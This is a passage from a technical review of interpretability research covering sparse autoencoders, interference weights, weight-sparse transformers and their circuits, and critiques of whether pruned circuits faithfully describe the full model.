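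The autoencoder's difficulty may come partly from being trained to reconstruct the activations, which it can do without finding the right features. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved that for regular arrangements, such as the triangle of three features in two dimensions, an autoencoder can reconstruct the activations as well as possible and still get the features wrong. When the feature strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, it gives 0.3, 0 and 0. Their analysis, which leaves out any penalty on activations, guarantees full recovery only when features are extremely rare.

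### Whether this extends to abstract concepts

The Sparse Transformer is a small model trained on simple text, and its scores are based on 100 of its 40,960 neurons. Korznikov and colleagues say that its neurons specialize in surface patterns, characters' states and storytelling conventions, and that a model of this size is too small to have features for abstract reasoning or world knowledge. They expect larger versions to be feasible but have not trained one. Very sparse layers can also leave neurons unused. In the main model, 3.5% of the neurons almost never fired, even though training kept restarting inactive ones. Doubling the width with the same limit on active neurons raised this to 22.9%.

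A different design provides some evidence about abstract concepts. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) built a language model from units whose values lie between 0 and 1 and which combine as "A and B" or "A and not B". To push each value v toward 0 or 1, the training penalized v(1 − v), which is zero at both ends. But a unit stuck at 1 minimizes this penalty just as well as one that switches between 0 and 1 depending on the input, and stuck units were easier to reach through training. Oskin had to add a second term that requires each unit to vary.

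With this correction, the model predicted text as well as a conventional one, and 78% of the values feeding its MLP units were both decisive and dependent on the input. Features tied to particular tokens had their own units, but even with clean individual units, abstract concepts were still spread over many of them, and more so in deeper layers.

### Sparse circuits in ordinary networks

Some of the apparent advantage of sparse designs may come from underestimating ordinary neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model, circuits made of neurons are as small as circuits made of autoencoder features for subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents".

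Two changes in method account for the result. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, whose entries are channels rather than neurons, and switching to the neurons inside the MLP made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better estimate of how much each neuron affects the answer removed the remaining difference. About 200 neurons then reproduced the model's preference between the two verb forms almost perfectly, and setting those neurons to their average values almost eliminated the preference.

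Using neurons also avoids the error from an autoencoder's inexact reconstruction of the activations. A second task required identifying a city's state and then naming that state's capital. The researchers found small groups of neurons for individual steps and changed the answer by adjusting them.

The result shows that an ordinary model can carry out a narrow task with few neurons, but not that those neurons are monosemantic. The agreement sentences all follow a few templates, so a neuron that tracks plural subjects in them could respond to something unrelated in other text without affecting the result. The other neurons were also held at their average values instead of being switched off, so they still contributed whatever stays constant across the sentences.

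Superposition may also be unnecessary when the task is simple enough. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) studied a one-layer transformer that forecasts time series such as electricity use and road traffic. The study trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes, from half to four times as many directions as the layer had neurons, then ran the forecaster on the reconstructed activations. If the layer stored many overlapping features, the larger autoencoders should have preserved the forecasts much better. On average, forecasting error differed by only 0.214% between the largest and smallest autoencoders. Amplifying the most active directions fivefold also barely changed the forecasts.

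A third test gave a less clear result. A layer without hidden features should leave much of an oversized autoencoder unused, but on most datasets over 90% of the directions were active. Yıldırım argues that these active directions improve only the reconstruction, not the forecast. He claims only that such models can forecast well without any sign of relying on superposition, not that they can never use it. Simple linear models do about as well on the same benchmarks, which suggests that the data contain few features worth storing. Making features share neurons would then help a network little, whether or not its design limits how many neurons can fire.

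## Networks with most weights set to zero

Even if every neuron in a network stood for exactly one feature, a reader would still need to know which features affect which others. The weights don't reliably show this, because superposition affects connections as well as neurons. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, explains that when features share dimensions, their connections have to share them too, so unrelated features end up connected. Researchers at OpenAI have tried to prevent this by training language models in which almost all weights are zero.

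### Connections that serve no purpose

The triangle example, which stores three features in two dimensions, already contains such connections. Its network should return each feature unchanged. That takes three connections of strength 1, one from each feature to itself. Multiplying out the weights (WᵀW) gives the connections it really has:

| From | To feature 1 | To feature 2 | To feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
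| Feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Feature 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The six connections of −0.5 exist only because three directions can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions. Researchers call the entries of this table virtual weights, because the network stores only the matrices that produce them. Virtual weights that are useless or harmful are called interference weights.

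Here the useful weights are twice as large as the others, so we can tell them apart by size. Olah and colleagues also built a toy model that had to reproduce a more complicated set of connections among 128 features in 16 dimensions. Its useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring the small ones no longer worked. They suggested, with low confidence, that interference weights may be the main obstacle to explaining a model as a whole instead of one output at a time.

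In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) then found such weights in a trained transformer with one layer and 2.9 million weights. They rewrote its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and computed the virtual weights that connect tokens, positions and features to one another and to the model's predictions. There are 331 million of these, over 100 times the number of weights the model stores.

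The training text includes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model completes by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to a next token is the one for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output, so someone who read the weights in order of size would start with a harmful connection.

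Turner and colleagues measured two properties of virtual weights. Effectiveness is how much the output probabilities change, for better or worse, when one removes the weight. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises. For a weight w that changes the score of a single next token, they estimate effectiveness as the average of

½w²s²p(1 − p)

where s is the strength of the weight's source and p is the probability that the model gives the next token. If other parts of the model have almost ruled a token out, p(1 − p) is close to zero and even a large weight changes little. With s = 1, a weight of 3 toward a token with a one-in-a-million probability scores 0.0000045. A weight of 1 toward a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.08, almost 18,000 times as much. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness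 instead of size moved "E" up to second place.

However, effectiveness does not fully separate useful weights from interference. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective ones were all helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range. One feature responds mainly to the ends of French and other European words, but its largest weights point to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved those weights down the list but still left harmful weights among the helpful ones.

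Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the model's loss by only 0.01, from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But the remaining 15% amount to about 50 million weights, far more than the original model had, and pruning to roughly the original number seriously damaged the model. In a larger random sample, almost half of the weights were helpful on average, so Turner and colleagues doubt that a better ranking would allow much more pruning. They suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that the same model might need far fewer connections in other units. However, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports a learned ranking that worked well on a toy model with 128 features, where removing the weights it ranked worst brought the loss below that of the full model.

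Interference weights are still part of the model. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that these weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. If so, an explanation that leaves them out could describe ordinary behavior well but miss failures on unusual inputs.

### Training with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited the connections during training instead of sorting them afterwards. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept shrank gradually, usually over the first half of training, to about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The zeroed weights still received updates, so a connection could return if its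 weight grew large enough. They also limited activations mildly, allowing one in four to be nonzero.

Weight sparsity makes individual channels matter, because rotating the residual stream would turn the model's few nonzero weights into many small ones. The researchers chose a normalization that does not subtract the mean, so a channel at zero stays at zero. One part of the model remains dense, a table of about 4 million entries that adjusts the prediction based only on the last token. The table is simple to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow which.

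A short post by Gao, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, presents weight sparsity as a straightforward way to ensure there are no interference weights. That is true if the neurons and channels are the features. A neuron that responded to two unrelated things would still pass signals about both along the same connections.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks to test whether the models were easier to read. In each task, the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one, it has to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to put either ".add" or "+=" after a variable's name, depending on whether the program created the variable as a set or a string.

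For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit's nodes are neurons, attention channels and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. They gave every node an on/off switch and trained the switches to reduce both the errors on the task and the number of nodes left on. A node that is off stays at its average activation over the training data. The target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer.

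On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted Python equally well. Part of this difference arises because size is measured in edges. In a dense network, every neuron in a circuit connects to every residual channel in it, so a circuit with the same number of nodes has more edges. The researchers also switched off only the circuit's nodes, which severely damaged the sparse model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient by this test. However, Drori (2026) presents evidence in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* that they can misrepresent the model's computation.

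Making a model sparser without changing its size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made its circuits smaller and its predictions better.

### Closing a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges, few enough to draw in full. In this task, an opening parenthesis and the quotation mark after it form a single token, either (" or ('. The circuit has two steps:

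1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on both tokens and so detects an opening quote. Another is positive on (" and negative on (', so its sign records the type of quote.
2. When the string is about to end, a later attention head looks back over the text. It uses the quote detector to decide where to attend and copies the recorded type from there. A positive value leads to a double closing quote and a negative value to a single one.

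Suppose the opening quote has an attention score of 5 and nine other tokens have scores of 0. The softmax then gives the opening quote 94% of the attention, so the head's output is almost exactly the recorded type.

This accounts for every step of the task, but the same parts may do other things in other code. Gao and colleagues checked the nodes against the whole training distribution and found that some, but not all, have exactly one meaning. The clearest is the channel that the attention head writes to, which is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They say they picked this example because it was so clean. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. That is few enough that the researchers hope someone could find such a circuit without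 knowing the task in advance.

### Counting brackets by averaging

Another task is to finish a Python list with "]" if it is flat and "]]" if it contains a nested list. The model has to keep track of how deeply nested it is, and its circuit does so in three steps:

1. The token "[" writes to three residual channels, which mark it as an open bracket.
2. An attention head attends equally to every token so far and therefore computes the average of this marker. It writes the result to one channel, whose size represents the nesting depth.
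3. A second head applies a threshold. If the depth is large enough, the head's attention shifts from a default setting to the text, and the model predicts "]]".

An average depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of brackets, so this method should make predictable mistakes. The table illustrates these mistakes with invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15.

| Text | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
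|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | ] (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with three open brackets | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | ]] (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted two of the model's mistakes from the circuit and then got the model to make them. A code comment with unmatched open brackets made the model close a flat list with two brackets. When nested lists became long enough, the model closed them with only one bracket. This second failure occurred in the full model, not just the pruned circuit, and it tracked the activation of the channel that holds the average. Dense models of similar ability also failed on longer lists.

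This is the strongest evidence for weight sparsity, because understanding the mechanism behind one narrow skill let the researchers predict how the model would behave on inputs unlike those they had studied. The result is weaker evidence about how the dense models work. They may compute the same average, but long lists could also be harder for them for other reasons.

The automatic search left unneeded nodes in the circuits, and the researchers spent about a day working by hand on each of the three they examined closely. In the bracket circuit, a later attention layer also writes to the depth channel. For their simplified account, they removed its contribution and scaled up the earlier layer's to compensate. They warn that this kind of rescaling can hide superposition, so they checked whether the later contribution merely repeats the earlier one. Removing the later contribution raised the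 model's loss on ordinary Python by 0.004, while replacing it with a value computed from the earlier one raised the loss by only 0.0007.

The bracket circuit is also more connected to the rest of the model than the string circuit. Its six channels have 283 connections to other parts, and components left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. The third circuit, for telling sets from strings, has 100 connections to the rest of the model. It first copies the variable's name to the place where the program creates the variable, then uses the name to look up the type when the variable appears again.

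### Cost and size

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. Gao and colleagues see room for improvement but argue that even specialized hardware could not make sparse models as efficient as dense ones. They consider it infeasible to train the most capable models this way.

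They also have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge. On harder tasks, each concept is spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though less than in dense models. Some nodes carry information in how strongly they activate. One node in the bracket circuit has three activation levels, for text outside a list, in a flat list and in a nested list. An explanation therefore has to cover how strongly the node activates as well as when.

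Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description fits, which is similar to Lillicrap and Kording's conjecture. In announcing the paper on the AI Alignment Forum (2025), Gao described the goal as a fully interpretable model about as capable as OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. In a comment on the announcement, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

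One way around the inefficiency of sparse models is to use one to explain a dense model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. For a string that opened with a double quote, they edited the sparse model's quote-type channel to indicate a single quote, then translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect.

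In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) started from the dense model and approximated each of its weight matrices as a product of two sparse ones, so that each unit in between connects to only a few inputs and a few outputs. After they did this throughout GPT-2's attention and MLP layers and retrained the nonzero values, the model's loss was 3.44. A model they trained sparsely from scratch, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45 but needed over 100 times as much text. Both had about a third as many nonzero weights as the original layers, so the comparison does not show that this method would work if only 1 weight in 1,000 were nonzero.

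### How much of the whole model is readable

Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied by hand because they looked simple. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead sampled individual weights and asked whether a short description could say when each one matters, across all kinds of text. For each weight, they followed these steps:

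1. Set the weight to zero, run the model on a body of text and record how much each prediction changes.
2. Show a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, the places that account for most of the change. Have it write 100 short Python functions that try to pick out such places, for example by checking whether the token is "import" or "from".
3. Score the functions and keep the best one.

To score a function, they switch the weight off everywhere except where the function is true. Recovery is the share of the damage that this undoes:

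recovery = 1 − (L_true − L) / (L_off − L)

L is the model's normal loss, L_off is the loss with the weight off everywhere, and L_true is the loss with the weight on only where the function is true. The inverse score is the same calculation with the weight on only where the function is false. A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse score near 0, so the overall score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. A weight counts as interpretable if this score is at least 0.75.

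Suppose the loss is 2.3000 with the weight and 2.3004 without it. If turning the weight on only in the described places gives a loss of 2.3001, recovery is 0.75. If turning it on only in all other places gives 2.3003, the inverse is 0.25, and the weight just passes.

A function that is true everywhere would get a perfect score, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reject any function that is true in more than half of all places. Below that limit, the score does not penalize broad functions. If a weight matters only on "import", a function that is true on every Python keyword still recovers all of the weight's effect. So when a description passes, the weight matters only in places the description covers, but it may not matter in most of them.

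The researchers also tested each description on text that the language model had not seen. In the strictest version of this test, they scored the description on ten separate samples. The weight passed only if the description's average score was high enough and reliably above what an uninformative description would get. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero MLP weights that passed.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples (robust) |
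|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the cleanest comparison because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same short stories. On the robust measure, the share of interpretable weights is over six times as high in the sparse model as in the dense one. The absolute percentages are less certain, because using a different language model to write the functions changed some rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

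The paper's abstract puts the share of interpretable weights at 12 to 31%, which is higher than the robust rates of 9.6% and 15.0%. The paper doesn't explain how that range was calculated. The nearest figures in its results are the sparse models' 17.2% and 35.3% on new text, and a rate of 20 to 30% for weights with a large effect on the loss. For all nonzero MLP weights, the robust rates are the safer estimate.

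Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that a zero weight needs no explanation, so the great majority of a sparse model's parameters are interpretable. But we learn little from this about what the model does. Of every 1,000 weights in a model that is 99% sparse, ten are nonzero, and at a rate of 15%, only one or two of those ten have a robust description.

Some of the parts that lack a simple description might have one in a richer language. The functions use only nearby tokens, so they cannot easily express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". One weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to close a string too early. The best function that used only the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. Letting the function use tokens up to eight positions back raised the score to 0.83.

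Even a good description of a weight covers only when the weight matters, not what it computes. But reading weights one by one can add detail that a neuron's activations don't show. In Drori's sparse model, one neuron fires on verbs such as "announced" and "whispered", and someone looking only at its activations would probably describe it as a detector of speech verbs. Of its 86 nonzero input weights, the researchers examined the 20 with the strongest effects. Six respond to speech verbs and raise the neuron's activation. Others respond to "thought" and "believed" and lower it, which keeps the neuron from treating verbs of thinking as verbs of speech.

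## Whether a pruned circuit is the model's own

Gao and colleagues found their circuits by pruning, which selects for circuits that are small and give the right answers. It doesn't select for circuits that reach those answers the way the full model does. Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, published in February 2026, tests whether they do.

### What Drori reproduced

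Drori trained four transformers with two layers each on short stories. One was dense, and in the other three between 1 weight in 64 and 1 weight in 500 was nonzero. Drori then pruned them on three tasks:

- Pronouns: continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she".
- Two names: continue "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her", matching the first name. This is a simple version of a standard test called indirect object identification (IOI).
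- Questions: end a sentence with a question mark or a period.

On the first two tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss, as Gao and colleagues had found. On the third, only two of them did, and by a smaller margin.

The circuits also looked readable. In the questions circuit, one attention channel is positive on words such as "do" and "why" and negative on pronouns, and its head attends more to earlier words. Suppose the first of two words gets 0.6 of the attention and the second gets 0.4. If the channel is 1 on "do" and −1 on "you", the head's output is 0.2 for "do you" and −0.2 for "you do", so the sign separates the question from the statement.

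But this describes the circuit with the rest of the model switched off. Drori ran four tests to check whether it also describes the full model.

### Four tests

Drori first pruned for a nonsense task, in which the model should predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these words about 95% probability. The real pronoun task takes about 10 nodes at a similar loss. Drori finds the difference somewhat reassuring but is worried that a nonsense circuit exists at all. It can exist partly because pruning has so many possible circuits to choose from. Even in a model with only 1,000 nodes, there are about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30. The model probably records whether a name is male or female, since the real task depends on it, and pruning may have found nodes that connect this record to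 the wrong words.

The second test compared attention patterns. In the full model, the attention head used by one pronoun circuit attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit contains no nodes for computing attention, so its head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because it kept only value channels that are large on names and close to zero elsewhere. If such a channel is 10 on the name and 0 on six other tokens, a head that gives the name 90% of its attention outputs 9, while a head that attends equally outputs 1.4. Either output is enough to identify the name's gender, but someone who read only the circuit would miss how the model finds the name.

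In the third test, nodes turned out to have different roles before and after pruning. Drori gives three examples:

| Task | Node's role in the pruned circuit | Same node in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Two names | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Two names | At the last word, shows the first name's gender | At the last word, does not depend on the first name |
| Questions | Negative on questions, near zero otherwise | At the last word, does not separate questions from statements |

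The first example is the mildest, because the node separates male names from female ones in both versions, and the versions differ by little more than a constant. In the other two examples, the node's activation where the circuit uses it no longer carries the information the explanation relies on.

Pruning a model to make it smaller can also change the role of a part that remains. GPT-2 has a well-studied circuit of 26 attention heads for indirect object identification (IOI). Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons, chosen for their small weights, and left all 26 heads in place. The heads that normally favor the correct name now favored the wrong one, and the model chose correctly only 17.7% of the time. A head's function therefore depends on parts outside the circuit.

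Drori's fourth test used the two-names task. In all the prompts used for pruning, the two names had opposite genders, so two rules gave the same answers:

| Prompt | Correct word | Rule 1: match the first name | Rule 2: use the opposite gender to the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him | him |
| when rita went to the shop, mia urged | her | her | him |

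The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it can't have been relying on rule 2 alone. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 of the runs reached the target loss. Many of these 77 circuits gave almost no probability to the correct word on same-gender prompts, which means they implemented only rule 2.

This is the most serious of the four results, because these circuits make wrong predictions about the model's behavior. Including same-gender prompts in the pruning data would rule out this particular mistake, but that fix is available only because Drori already knew about both rules. Someone studying an unfamiliar task wouldn't know which prompts to add.

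### The normalization loophole

Such small circuits can reach a low loss partly because the model's final layer normalization rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model turns it into predictions. Pruning removes most of what the nodes write to the stream, so the stream shrinks and the normalization enlarges what is left. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. It splits the stream into the part that favors the correct word and everything else, and normalizes the whole stream to a length of 10.

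| Version | Part favoring the correct word | Everything else | Length | Correct part after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 10 | 30 | 31.6 | 3.2 |
| Pruned circuit | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Pruned circuit, frozen scale | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

The pruned circuit supplies only a tenth of the model's support for the correct word, but it favors that word more strongly than the full model does. When the normalization uses the full model's scale, as in the last row, the circuit's contribution stays small.

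Drori froze the scale by running the full model on each batch of text, saving the numbers its normalization layers divided by, and using them in the pruned model. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. This suggests the original circuits left out many nodes that each add a little to the model's answer.

Freezing the scale did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. It produced circuits that did better on same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 channels, but worse in the model with 1,024. Drori found this surprising but still thinks freezing is the right choice. All 100 runs for each model and task shared the same pruning settings, so one model may have had luckier settings than the other.

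Gao and colleagues' method has a similar loophole. After pruning, they adjust the scale and offset of the circuit's final scores to reduce the loss, and say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. Suppose a circuit scores the correct word only 0.1 above the alternative, giving the correct word a probability of 52%. Multiplying the scores by 30 raises that to 95%. The correct word ranks first in both cases, but its high probability comes from the adjustment.

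### What the choice of ablation changes

Gao and colleagues held the removed nodes at their average activation over the training data, whereas Drori set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. A commenter on the post reported generally finding the opposite in similar experiments. In hindsight, Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, although a task as simple as choosing a pronoun would then have taken about 100 nodes. The four tests therefore show what can go wrong with this kind of pruning, but not that the circuits Gao and colleagues published are wrong.

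The two methods can also test different things, as the post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* explains for IOI. Setting nodes to zero removes everything they contribute, including the information that a name should come next. If researchers use averages over IOI prompts, that information stays, and the circuit only has to choose between the names. Averages over general text, which Gao and colleagues use, are closer to zero ablation in this respect. The post tested three published circuits and found that their faithfulness scores depended heavily on such details. Two of them, including the IOI circuit, were much less faithful than originally reported.

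*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes a third option, setting each removed part to whichever constant gives the lowest loss. This method produced smaller circuits with lower losses than earlier methods. Drori's results are a reason for caution, because zero ablation also gave smaller circuits, and those misdescribed the model.

All these methods usually judge a circuit by its output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, for example, faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that the circuit keeps when everything else is at its average:

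faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

Each term is a score on the task, and "nothing" is the score when every node is set to its average. If the full model scores 4, the circuit scores 3.8 and "nothing" is 0, faithfulness is 0.95. This measures what Gauderis and colleagues call behavioral faithfulness. A circuit that follows rule 2 could score just as high on opposite-gender prompts.

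Gao and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that averaging is an imperfect test. They said that full confidence would require some version of causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs that, if the explanation is right, should make no difference. They appear not to have published a direct reply to Drori, and the abstract of their ICML 2026 paper still describes the circuits as validated "with considerable rigor".

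They did use the bracket-counting circuit to predict the full model's mistakes on long lists, which is their one result of the kind that Drori's circuits failed to produce. But this doesn't test their other circuits.

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but says the results reveal little about whether training sparse models is a good idea. However, the main evidence for training them is that their circuits are about 16 times smaller, a figure that comes from pruning. Drori therefore proposes finding a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

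Drori checked how many of the model's 20 most important nodes each circuit includes, ranking nodes by how much the loss rises when each is removed alone. Every circuit included few of them. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no visible meaning, so they may only keep the model's activations in their normal range. Leaving them out would then do little harm to an explanation.

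Sparse weights don't always lead to smaller circuits in image models. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed most of the weights from vision transformers after training and then searched for circuits. The dense model's circuits contained 7.3% of its attention heads and MLP units, and the pruned models' circuits contained 0.45 to 1.52 percentage points more. The size of the difference also depended on the method of ablation. When all nodes were counted, circuits in a model with 90% of its weights removed were 1.46 points larger than the dense model's if ablated nodes took their average values. If ablated nodes took values from images of another class, the difference was 0.18 points, too small to distinguish from zero. These models were dense during their original training and kept far more of their weights than Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, so the result doesn't contradict theirs.

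### Letting an adversary choose what to remove

In another comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on splitting up model weights suggested that circuits like these pass because pruning removes all the other nodes at once, and some of those nodes may be important but cancel one another. Suppose a model's score is the sum of 2 from K, 5 from A and −5 from B. Removing A and B together leaves the score at 2, although removing either one alone would change it.

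| Parts removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| A and B | 2 |
| A only | −3 |
| B only | 7 |

Removing A and B together doesn't change the output, so the remaining part, K, looks like the whole circuit. But removing either one alone does change the output, which shows that both matter. A search can also remove A and keep B, producing a result that the model never gives.

The commenter proposed having an adversary choose which nodes to remove. The researcher picks the nodes to keep, and an optimization procedure searches the rest for the combination whose removal does the most damage. In the example, it would remove only A or only B, and K would fail. The commenter adds that this makes freezing the normalization unnecessary, because the adversary can leave most of the other nodes on. The residual stream then stays near its normal size, so a circuit can't depend on its shrinking.

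In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) built this test into a method for explaining whole models. They split each weight matrix of a small language model into a sum of simple pieces and trained a second network to predict how important each piece is on each token. The adversary may remove some or all of a piece with an importance of 0, but must leave a piece with an importance of 1 intact. Training rewards explanations in which few pieces are important and the model's predictions stay about the same whatever the adversary removes.

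On average, only 205 of about 10,000 pieces in use had any importance on a given token. When the researchers kept only those, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about the same as its loss 12% of the way through training. They then gave the adversary more and more steps to find damaging combinations. KL divergence measures how far the resulting predictions are from the original ones, with 0 meaning no difference.

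| Adversary's steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 roughly means that likely words typically get a little under half their original probability. At 160 steps, little is left of the original predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues say that their explanation is not robust to an adversary this strong, but argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable. According to the comment on Drori's post, an unrestricted adversary can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in the nodes it controls. The commenter's group therefore makes the adversary choose one combination for a whole batch of text instead of a new one for each input. It is still an open question how strong an adversary an explanation should withstand.

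Researchers can also test a circuit on inputs chosen to make it fail. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the inputs on which each of three published circuits differed most from the full model. The circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) and for completing code documentation did not behave like the model on these inputs. For Drori's two-names task, such a search would find same-gender prompts if they were among the candidates.

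### Circuits and features in random networks

Drori gives the trained model a nonsense task that it can't have learned. Another control is to use an untrained model on the original task. Drori cites two earlier studies in which a mask, which switches off parts of a network, was enough to make networks with random weights do well on vision tasks.

Choosing parts can replace training because a large random network contains so many combinations. Suppose five connections run from the same input x to the same output, with random weights of 0.7, −0.4, 0.3, −1.1 and 0.6. Together they compute 0.1x. Keeping only the first and third gives x, and keeping only the last two gives −0.5x. Twenty connections have over a million subsets, so one of them will usually come close to any moderate target. Someone who finds that subset has learned something about the network, but not what the whole network computes.

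One commenter thought this was just the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a large random network contains small subnetworks that can be trained alone to about the accuracy of the whole. The commenter compared pruning to searching through randomly shaped pieces of metal until one works as a screw, and argued that the shape of a real screw is still informative. Drori replied that lottery tickets still need training once found, whereas the masked networks work with their random weights unchanged. The commenter accepted the correction. But the screw comparison is still partly right, because a circuit in a trained network may well be there for a purpose. The control tests whether finding a circuit is evidence that it is.

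Sparse autoencoders need the same control. Heap and colleagues tested models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and found that autoencoders often score about as well on random transformers as on trained ones. In the largest model, scores for how accurately text descriptions fitted the features overlapped between the trained and random versions, but in the smallest model the random versions did worse. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

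The noise control suggests why random networks score so well. A random network still passes along which token it received, so an autoencoder can find features such as "fires on this word". The description of such a feature can be correct even though the network did not learn it. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activate each feature, which showed a difference that the description scores miss. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In random models, they still responded to only one or a few.

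An autoencoder can also learn the wrong features when true ones exist. Korznikov and colleagues, who found that autoencoders with frozen random parts scored nearly as well as fully trained ones, made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct number of directions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, but three designs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most common. The best design recovered 43%, though it recovered 99.9% when all features were equally common.

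### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that all these failures need the same remedy. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested many small regions without correcting for how often one would appear to respond by chance.

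The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, to be reported with its uncertainty and tested against a null hypothesis. One runs the same method on the trained network and on B copies with random weights. If k of the copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

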